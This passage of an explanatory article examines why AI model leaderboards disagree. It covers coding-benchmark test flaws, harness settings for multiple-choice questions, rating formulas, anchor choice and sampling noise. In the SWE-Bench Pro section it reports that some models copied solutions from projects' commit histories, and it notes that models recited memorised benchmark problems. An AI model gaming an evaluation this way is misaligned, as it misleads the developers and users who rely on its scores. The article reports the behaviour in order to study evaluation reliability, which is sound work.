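| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by both standards, but GPT-5 falls from second to joint last and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from fourth to second. METR does not claim that the order changed, and it warns that the time horizons are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. But it found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so GPT-5 probably did fall relative to them. The top three models were only three patches apart on the tests, so a modest difference in code quality could reorder them.

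METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study covers only one benchmark and one agent program, the maintainers worked without a live project's automatic checks, and newer models may do better. METR's *Research Update*, a 2025 pilot, had found a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but METR's own reviewers found none of the 15 patches they read ready to merge.

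### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't specify.

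One problem asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The programmer who originally fixed it wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The problem description doesn't mention the name, so a model can solve the problem, call its function something else and fail. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

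About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure improvement.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tried to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recite problems or human fixes from the benchmark. All three could do so for some problems, which means they had seen those problems in training.

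Strict tests distort rankings when they lower some models' scores more than others', which can happen when a model remembers details of the solution from its training. Suppose a benchmark has 84 sound problems and 16 whose tests require a name that the problem never mentions. Two models each solve 60 of the sound problems, but one also remembers the required name in eight of the other 16, while the other remembers none. They score 68% and 60%, and the 8-point lead reflects what the first model saw in training, not how well it programs.

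METR's check of rejected patches seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one problem. The results differ partly because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether particular rejected patches were correct. A weak model can fail an unfair test with a patch that is wrong anyway. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random. Its main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, so its 24-point gap is somewhat too large if unfair failures are more common than the sample suggests.

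OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249.

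Some tests were too strict, and some prompts left out requirements or misled the model. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the main fault for 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the agents' figure. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

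A strict test penalises a model that solves problems in its own way, and a loose test rewards one that stops early. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because the balance between them depends on the benchmark and on how the models tend to solve problems.

### Writing the maintainer's standards into the score

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to correct both errors. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asked maintainers of open-source projects to build tasks from their own code and to write down what a patch would need before they would merge it. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They don't read the models' patches. An automatic procedure applies their standards instead, and it has several parts:

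- Ordinary tests check whether the patch solves the problem. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the patch's own function names and wording, so that a correct solution doesn't fail over a name.
- The project's existing build and style checks have to pass.
- The model's own tests have to fail on the original code. A test that passes before the fix can't have detected the bug.
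- A scope check limits which files the patch may change and by how much.
- An LLM judge reads the patch for qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

Maintainers mark each criterion as either a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a merge, or a lesser sign of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

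One task shows what this adds to unit tests. The model has to send every warning in a C++ project through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

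Each task's author looked for loopholes by trying to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the original to see whether it failed. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The scores still depend partly on an LLM judge, but it marks each patch against a written standard, and Tripathi and colleagues found this kind of scoring fairly resistant to tone. A more direct check would repeat METR's method by having maintainers review patches without seeing the grades.

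The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October 2026. Compared with version 1.1, it has 43% more blockers, draws on 55% more projects, and has reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug and similar code nearby has the same bug, the model should fix both. Cognition argues that most coding benchmarks spell out the task in detail, whereas users often give a short request and expect the model to work out the rest.

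| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 1st, still 1st |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 2nd, still 2nd |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 3rd to 6th |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 4th to 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 5th to 4th |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 6th to 5th |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 7th to 8th |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 8th to 7th |

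Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.71, so four of the 28 pairs are in a different order. Three of those pairs include SWE-2, which is Cognition's own model, so the company at least did not design the new version to favor it. The tasks and the criteria both changed, so the table can't show which caused the drop. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

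Automatically graded coding benchmarks also rank the same models differently. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for seven models on four of these benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 came second on three and sixth on the fourth, DeepSWE. SWE-2 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (92.8% to 89.9%), but much lower on Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% to 57.9%). Six of the seven models scored between 88% and 93% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which makes them hard to tell apart on that version.

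### Reading the answer to a multiple-choice question

Multiple-choice tests avoid many of these problems because each question has a fixed answer key. But a program still has to put the question to the model and work out which option the model chose. Researchers call this program a harness, and its settings affect the score.

The most obvious method is to let the model write a reply and then search it for an option label, a step called answer extraction. A harness that converts the reply to capitals and takes the first standalone letter from A to D correctly extracts B from "The answer is B", but it extracts A from "A close call, but B". If the harness stops the model after a few tokens, a reply that starts by restating the question may be cut off before the answer. Most harnesses mark a reply wrong when they can't extract an answer, which is how one assistant in RSI Arena scored below random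 guessing on GPQA.

A harness can also skip the reply and use the model's probabilities. It takes the text of each option as a possible continuation of the question and picks the one that the model finds most likely. Long options contain more tokens, and each token lowers the total probability, so many harnesses use the average per token:

score of an option = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n,

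where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the option's n tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

Suppose one answer option has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and another has four with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The first has the higher total probability (0.20 against 0.12), but the second has the higher average log-probability per token (−0.53 against −0.80). The model's chosen answer therefore depends on whether the harness adjusts for length, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

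A choice of this kind caused a public dispute in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a leaderboard that included MMLU, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face traced the difference to three implementations of MMLU. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. Stanford's version checked whether the correct letter was the most likely of all possible next tokens. The leaderboard's version compared the probabilities of the full answers. The choice of implementation also changed whether LLaMA 65B ranked above Falcon 40B, a rival model. LLaMA scored about 64% with the first two implementations and 49% with the third, while Falcon scored about 56% or 57% with the first two and 53% with the third.

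### The same questions under 26 settings

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) measured how much such settings affect a whole ranking. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests. Combining four prompt wordings with six option orders gave 24 settings, and two more settings used probabilities instead of written replies. The models always wrote their most likely reply, so random variation did not affect the results.

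The top model, Gemma 4 31B, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. On average, 85% of the answers that a model got right under the standard setting became wrong under at least one other. The winner changed too:

| How the prompt ends | Option labels | Winner across option orders | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the letter only:" | A. | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 87–89% |
| "The correct option is" | (A) | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 81–82% |
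| "Your choice:" | A) | Gemma 4 31B in four, Qwen3 14B in two | 74–75% |
| "Answer (1-4):" | 1. | Qwen3 14B in all six | 60–63% |
| "Answer:" (probabilities, two versions) | none | Llama 3.3 70B in one, Mixtral 8x7B in the other | 61% |

The two wins under probabilities were by one question and three questions, so they are effectively ties. Qwen's wins with digit labels were by 91 to 292 questions, far too many to be chance. Mixtral's near-tie for first is striking because it ranked 11th of 12 under the standard setting. Kendall's τ between the standard ranking and the others averaged 0.42, so changing the setting reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs on average.

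Parupudi then asked which questions produce the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 settings or wrong under all 26, and fragile otherwise. Gemma 4 31B led Llama 3.3 70B by 176 questions under the standard setting. Only 75 questions were stable for both models, and those contributed one question to the lead. The rest, which were fragile for at least one of the models, contributed the other 175, or 99.4%. Across the ten neighbouring pairs with a gap, fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap. On the questions that were stable for both models, the two models had identical results in five of the 11 pairs and differed on one question in four pairs. In the other two pairs, the differences cancelled out.

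Parupudi concludes that the order of neighbouring models is "not in the data". The 95.7% figure doesn't support that by itself, because one different result in 26 is enough to make a question fragile, and almost every question is. On average, only about 154 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models in a pair, so about 96% were fragile for at least one. If a real difference in ability were spread evenly over all the questions, the fragile ones would still account for about 96% of the gap.

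The definition also makes two models likely to tie on stable questions. They differ on one only if one model is right under all 26 settings and the other is wrong under all 26. A somewhat better model would more often be right under, say, 20 settings while its rival is right under 12, which makes the question fragile for both. Parupudi's results fit this explanation, since the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones were fragile for 96% of models, compared with 85% for all questions.

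The reversals are better evidence that some models' ranks depend on the harness. Gemma 4 12B led Qwen3 14B by three questions under the standard setting but lost to it under 21 of the 26 settings. Llama 3.1 8B lost to Mixtral under 19. But Qwen3 32B fell behind the much smaller Qwen3 4B under only one setting, and Mixtral never fell behind Llama 3.2 3B. As with human votes and benchmarks, the order is more dependable when the models are further apart.

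Parupudi also compared the three kinds of setting by counting only the answers that stayed correct when a setting changed. By this count, accuracy averaged 60% when the order of the options changed, 40% when the prompt format changed, and 31% when the harness switched from written replies to probabilities. It averaged 11% when all three changed. Evaluators often fix the order of the options, which mattered least, but many papers don't mention how the harness read the answer.

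These figures don't isolate the causes. The prompts with digit labels also dropped the instruction to give the label "only", and the harness cut every reply off after eight tokens. Gemma may have known the answers but started its replies with other words. Parupudi's scores count unreadable replies as wrong, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. The settings that use probabilities also change the task, because the prompt no longer lists the options for the model to compare. The 31% therefore reflects both hiding the options and reading the answer differently.

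Another flaw was that, in the standard setting, the first option was correct for all 679 questions from one of the tests, TruthfulQA. Removing those questions reduced the number of models that could rank first from four to three, but barely changed the other main results. The study covers only four-option questions and open models, so it doesn't measure how much the harness affects the leading commercial models or coding benchmarks. Coding scores also depend on settings such as reasoning effort. Lu and colleagues run each model at every available effort level and report the one where it scores best, which may not be the one a user would pay for.

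## Can the ranking change when only the arithmetic changes?

Parupudi's settings changed what the models were given or how a program read their replies. A ranking can also change when every answer and every judgement stays the same, because it depends on which formula someone chooses to combine hundreds of scores or votes.

### The higher average or the most wins

Suppose a judge scores two models' answers to five prompts from 0 to 10.

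| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 1 |

B has the higher mean, but A wins 80% of the comparisons, which would put it about 240 Bradley–Terry points ahead. A's mean is lower because it scored eight points below B on the last prompt, twice its combined lead on the other four. The win rate counts the last prompt as one loss, and would still do so if A had scored 7 on it.

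*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows when the two formulas disagree. The mean favours A if the average of A's score minus B's on each prompt is above zero, and a Bradley–Terry comparison of the two models favours A if the median of those differences is above zero. Here the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −8, so the average is −0.8 and the median is 1. Averaging also ignores which scores belong to the same prompt. If one model scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on five prompts and another scores 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, their means and medians are identical, yet the second model does better on four of the five.

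The choice often matters in practice. Peyrard and colleagues recalculated 296 evaluations of summarization, translation, image captioning and dialogue systems, and in about 30% of them the mean, the median and Bradley–Terry did not all rank the same system first. They recommend replacing the mean with Bradley–Terry. They argue that anyone who trusts the mean when the two disagree must believe that the better system does worse on most of the test. That belief is reasonable when some failures are much more serious than others. If A's zero was dangerous medical advice, four slightly better letters would not make up for it. But if the zero came from a program that misread a correct answer, counting wins limits how much that error affects the ranking.

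Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, deliberately created rare failures. Their data included the output of six systems that tried to rewrite texts to reverse their emotional tone. They copied each system's output, added long random strings to 5% of the texts in the copy, and ranked all twelve sets. Llama 2 came fourth and its damaged copy ninth by average edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to reach a reference text. The same two sets came third and fifth by Bradley–Terry ratings.

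The cause was partly the averaging and partly the metric. Edit distance has no upper limit, so one very long string can outweigh many good texts. On chrF, which measures character overlap on a scale from 0 to 100, the damaged copy of Llama 2 ranked directly behind the original. Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that overall scores can underestimate strong models that make rare but large errors. Whether a model that adds gibberish to one text in twenty is strong depends on what it is used for.

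In another of their tests, counting wins gave a misleading ranking. Nine programs estimated the probability that a comment was toxic, and the program whose estimate was closer to the correct label won each comparison. For a toxic comment, estimates of 0.97 and 1 are both right, but the program that gave 1 wins. XGBoost, which gave only 0s and 1s, had the lowest accuracy of the nine and the highest Bradley–Terry rating. Across all nine, the rank correlation between accuracy and Bradley–Terry rating was −0.23.

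Levtsov and Ustalov then rounded every estimate to 0 or 1, so that a program could lose a comparison only by misclassifying. The correlation rose to 0.93, even though 88% of comparisons were now ties. (Accuracy here means agreement with the majority verdict of the nine programs, which served as the "correct" label.) But on a test with five grades of sentiment, rounding lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.69.

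### When every model beats one rival

With three models, a win count can fail to produce any order at all. Suppose a judge gives these scores on three prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on two prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The judge ranked the three models without contradiction on each prompt, and the cycle appears only when the prompts are combined. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. All three models have a mean of 2, and a Bradley–Terry fit to all the comparisons gives them equal ratings.

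A benchmark that compares every model with one fixed opponent, or anchor, would hide the cycle. It sorts the models by their win rate against the anchor, which itself counts as 50%:

| Anchor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (67%) | A (50%) | B (33%) |
| B | A (67%) | B (50%) | C (33%) |
| C | B (67%) | C (50%) | A (33%) |

Each model comes first once. With A as the anchor, C finishes above B, although B wins when the two meet directly.

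An LLM judge can also produce a cycle on a single prompt, preferring model A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that normally compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models clearly differed in strength, and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the share was 21% to 23% for every set of models, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

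In the four sets of three models that Xu and colleagues examined closely, 178 of GPT-4 Turbo's 180 cycles involved position bias, meaning that it changed its preference in at least one comparison when the answers swapped places. The researchers argue that judges also have rock-paper-scissors preferences that don't depend on position, but the other two cycles are weak evidence for that.

Although single prompts produced cycles, Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates of 20 models, as long as the judge saw each pair in both orders. The choice of anchor still affected the ranking. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each won half of their direct comparisons, but GPT-4o did slightly better against Llama 3 70B (68% to 67%) and GPT-4 Turbo did better against Claude 3 Opus (72% to 68%). Win rates from 805 prompts have a margin of error of up to about 3 points, so GPT-4o's one-point lead may well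 be chance.

The team then used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 anchors. On average, two anchors agreed on the rank of 61% of the models. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because a move of one place counts as much as a move of ten.

Comparing every pair of models, as in a round-robin tournament, removes the need for an anchor. With an adjustment for answer length, this raised Kendall's τ with Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order instead of 17. The length adjustment made a larger difference, reducing the number of reversed pairs from 35 to 17 with a fixed anchor, probably in part because the human ranking was also style-controlled.

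A full tournament takes many comparisons because a new model has to face all the existing ones. Xu and colleagues tested a shorter schedule that works like a binary search. The schedule chooses each opponent based on the new model's results so far, so the model is soon compared with others of about its own strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, it needs five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament.

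### What a better anchor can and can't fix

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tested anchors on a larger scale, having five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. For one judge, DeepSeek-V3, the anchor-based rankings had an average τ of 0.90 with its all-pairs ranking, which corresponds to about 11 reversed pairs out of 231. Their average τ with Arena's human ranking was 0.48, or about 60 reversed pairs.

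The all-pairs ranking explains the contrast, because it has no anchor and yet its τ with the human ranking was only 0.495, or about 58 reversed pairs out of 231. Replacing an average anchor with the complete set of comparisons therefore brings the ranking from DeepSeek-V3's judgments only about two pairs closer to the voters' ranking. The remaining 58 reversals come from differences between the judge and the voters, differences between Arena-Hard's prompts and the voters' own, and noise in both rankings. A better formula can't make the judge agree with people, though it can recover the judge's own order from fewer comparisons.

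A poor anchor can still distort the ranking. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. The ranking it produced had a τ of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking and 0.32 with the human one. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and such prompts give little information about which of the other models is better. The researchers call a prompt informative for two models if the models receive different verdicts against the anchor, counting a narrow loss and a clear loss as different. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with the mid-ranked o3 Mini.

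The choice of anchor affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. If one model beats another on 55% of informative prompts, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to show reliably that it is better. That means about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than Arena-Hard has. For a leaderboard, the researchers recommend using a mid-performing model as the anchor. For three models or fewer, they recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more judgements than using an outside anchor.

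They also conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. The gap between the best and worst anchors was 0.18 to 0.31 in τ with the human ranking, depending on the judge, while the gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18 when they ranked using all pairs. But there were 22 anchors and only five judges, and more options usually produce a wider gap. For DeepSeek-V3, the standard deviation across anchors was only 0.06, so most anchors gave similar results. Six anchors agreed with voters better than the all-pairs ranking did, probably by luck.

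### Which part of the method matters most?

Gao and colleagues varied the prompts, the judge, the form of the question and the calculation separately. They ranked 18 models with each combination and compared every ranking with Arena's human ranking. Only one part changes in each row of the table, and the figures are Spearman's ρ with Arena's ranking.

| What changes | What stays the same | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
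|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (12 models) | AlpacaEval prompts, two-way choices, Bradley–Terry | −0.13 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.91 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Calculation | AlpacaEval prompts, pointwise scores from Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 (median) | 0.88 (Bradley–Terry) |
| Calculation | AlpacaEval prompts, pointwise scores from GPT-4o | 0.85 (mean) | 0.88 (Bradley–Terry) |
| Form of choice | AlpacaEval prompts, Llama 3.1 70B, Bradley–Terry | 0.50 (five grades) | 0.90 (two-way) |
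| Prompts | Qwen 2.5 72B, two-way choices, Bradley–Terry | 0.49 (AlpacaEval) | 0.84 (Arena-Hard) |
| Prompts | GPT-4o, two-way choices, Bradley–Terry | 0.88 (AlpacaEval) | 0.94 (Arena-Hard) |

The choice of judge mattered most, partly because the judges ranged from a weak model to a very strong one. The three best judges on AlpacaEval all scored between 0.88 and 0.91, so switching between good judges would make little difference.

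The calculation had a large effect on Llama 3.1 70B's scores and almost none on GPT-4o's. Gao and colleagues found that smaller open judges gave most answers very similar scores, so the models' averages hardly differed. Converting the scores into wins on each prompt kept the small differences between answers to the same question. With Llama 3.1 70B, the mean gave a ρ of 0.56, between the values for the median and Bradley–Terry. A developer who reported only the mean might have blamed the judge for a problem that the calculation caused.

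No formula was best in every case. When Mixtral 8x7B scored answers to Arena-Hard prompts, ρ was 0.67 with the mean and 0.27 with Bradley–Terry. AlpacaEval's prompts sometimes produced better agreement with Arena than Arena-Hard's did, although Gao and colleagues write that Arena-Hard's were always better. For example, when they converted Llama 3.1 70B's scores into wins, ρ was 0.88 on AlpacaEval and 0.72 on Arena-Hard.

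For two-way choices between every pair of models, the Bradley–Terry ranking was identical to the ranking by win rate. The two rankings always match when all models meet the same opponents equally often, because the Bradley–Terry order then depends only on each model's total wins. They can differ only when the matchups are uneven, as they are on Arena.

### Four formulas for the same votes

Daynauth and colleagues applied four rating formulas to the same 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, each of which had been in between 954 and 30,416 comparisons. The formulas were Bradley–Terry, Elo, Glicko (a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and a Markov chain, in which imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a past comparison. The rank correlations between the four rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. On a smaller collection, in which 11 models had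 each been in just over 500 comparisons, they ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The uneven number of comparisons per model probably explains much of the greater disagreement on Arena.

Elo was the most sensitive to its settings, especially k. With k at 32, a model that wins its last five games against equally rated opponents gains about 73 points, if the opponents' ratings stay fixed. With k at 3, it gains about 7. Researchers often try to cancel the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes many times and averaging the results. In the smaller collection, Daynauth and colleagues found that some ranks were still unstable after 1,000 shuffles, and that k values of 3 and 5 produced different rankings.

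Daynauth and colleagues also took sets of three models in which the votes favoured the first over the second and the second over the third, and checked how often each formula ranked them in that order. On Arena, Bradley–Terry did so in 77% of cases, Elo in 68%, Glicko in 57% and the Markov chain in 51%. They advise against using Elo for language models, and recommend Glicko for large datasets in which models are compared unequal numbers of times and Bradley–Terry for most others.

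Elo did better in a test of prediction. Daynauth and colleagues fitted each formula to three-quarters of the Arena votes, then used it to predict how many comparisons each model would win in the rest. Elo scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect, Glicko 0.88, Bradley–Terry 0.82 and the Markov chain 0.77. They attribute Bradley–Terry's weakness to its overestimating the strength of models that win very often, such as GPT-4 Turbo. That overestimate is surprising, because a standard Bradley–Terry fit reproduces every model's total wins in the votes used to fit it. Bradley–Terry's lower score may come from details such as the treatment of ties, so it is a weak reason to prefer Elo. On the smaller collection, all four formulas scored 0.87 or 0.88.

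### Near-copies and Luce's axiom

All of these formulas give each model one number for its strength. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce stated this assumption in 1959 as his choice axiom.

In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The axiom implies that the commuter will now choose each of the three a third of the time. A real commuter would more likely keep driving half the time and split the rest between the buses. The economist Gérard Debreu first made this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music as his example.

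Language models come in families of near-copies, such as successive versions of one model or its larger and smaller sizes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to test whether these families break the rule. Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test the full rule, but they can test one consequence, that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1.

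Unrelated models followed this rule closely, but relatives did not. Llama 3 70B's results against other models implied that it would win 60.3% of decisive votes against Llama 3 8B. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes, as if its lead were 105 rating points instead of 73. To measure the effect in general, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the rating gap between related models by a factor k (unrelated to Elo's k):

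log-odds that A wins = k × (a − b),

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models. The best fit was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a k of 1.37, a 100-point lead wins 69% of comparisons instead of 64%. The figure for versions rests on only 17 pairs of models, and its 95% interval runs from 1.20 to 1.76. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar but less certain results.

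A likely explanation is that near-copies share most of their quirks. A voter's reaction to an answer depends on the model's overall quality and on many other things, such as whether its tone suits that voter. If both answers have the same tone, it can't influence the choice, and the few remaining differences decide the vote. If the random parts of a voter's reactions to two related answers have a correlation of r, and there is no such correlation for unrelated models, then

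k = 1 / √(1 − r).

A correlation of 0.47 gives the observed 1.37. In line with this explanation, votes were more decisive between models whose answers were similar in wording and formatting. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor of how decisive the votes were. Voters also declared ties more often between two versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Closely related models therefore tend either to tie or to produce a fairly clear winner.

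To test the axiom itself, the team had four LLM judges choose among two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. Under the axiom, replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two should not change the odds between those two. The replacement raised the odds of the dissimilar answer over the copied one by about 10%, so the near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it copied. The effect was smaller and uncertain when the team compared choices prompt by prompt, and it was clear for only two of the four judges. Part of it may arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts, which would shift the pooled totals even if the judges followed the axiom on every prompt.

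Correcting for related models hardly changed the leaderboard. Ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points and at most 8, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the ratings. A different correction, based on how similar the answers were, moved some ratings by up to 21 points in the 2025 votes.

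The ordinary ratings are less reliable for predicting how often a new version will beat the old one, because they make the contest look closer than it is. A company that wants this win rate should compare the two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated it with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models had an error of about 2.5 points, and adding votes did not reduce it. By the usual formula for sampling error, direct voting becomes more accurate after about 400 votes.

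## How much of the disagreement is noise or drift?

If Arena collected new votes on the same models and applied the same formula, the new leaderboard would differ a little from the old one. Two judging methods can therefore rank a pair of models in opposite orders even when both measure the same thing. How often that happens depends mainly on the number of votes or prompts and on how close the models are.

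### The margin of error of a rating

Suppose two models meet in 250 votes and each wins half. The standard error of a win rate p after n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.2 percentage points here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.2 points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the margin is about 43 rating points.

The last column of the table gives the chance that two unbiased methods, each using its own votes, will disagree about which model is ahead if one model really is 20 points better.

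| Direct votes per method | Margin, win rate | Margin, rating points | Chance of opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 68 | 41% |
| 250 | 6.2 | 43 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 22 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 1.8 | 12 | 0.2% |

In Bakshi and colleagues' 2024 data, the variance of Arena votes was 1.71 times what the formula assumes. In their 2025 data, it was 1.13 times. The 2024 figure would widen the 43-point margin to 56. The formula treats votes as independent, but some visitors vote many times and the mix of prompts changes. Part of the extra variance may also come from the Bradley–Terry model fitting some pairs badly.

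The difference between two ratings includes the error in both. If each model has 250 votes against other opponents, each rating has a margin of 43 points, and the difference between them has a margin of 43 × √2, or about 61 points. The two models' separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches 86 points, so a gap between 61 and 86 points exceeds the margin even though the intervals overlap.

Models on a benchmark usually answer the same questions, which lets us estimate the difference between their scores more precisely. Suppose two models score 79% and 77% on the same 500 tasks. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of 5.1 points. But if both models pass or both fail 450 of the tasks, and of the other 50 the first model alone passes 30 and the second alone passes 20, the margin is only 2.8 points. That is still larger than the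 2-point lead, so the lead is too small to trust.

For more complicated scores, researchers often use a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a random set of votes or prompts from the original data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ranking each time. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 such sets for RSI Arena, where each assistant had fewer than 160 votes on average.

### What noise does to a correlation

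Noise also lowers the correlation between two rankings. If each method's score for a model is a true value plus random error, the errors make the scores more spread out without making them move together. The result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where a method's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences. With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.67. Even two methods that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only 0.75. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one.

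The formula assumes that each method's errors are unrelated to the true values and to the other method's errors. Two LLM judges that read the same answers break the second condition. If a model happens to do well on the chosen prompts, both judges will overrate it, and their correlation will be too high. The formula is also only approximate for ranks, because it applies to ordinary correlations of scores.

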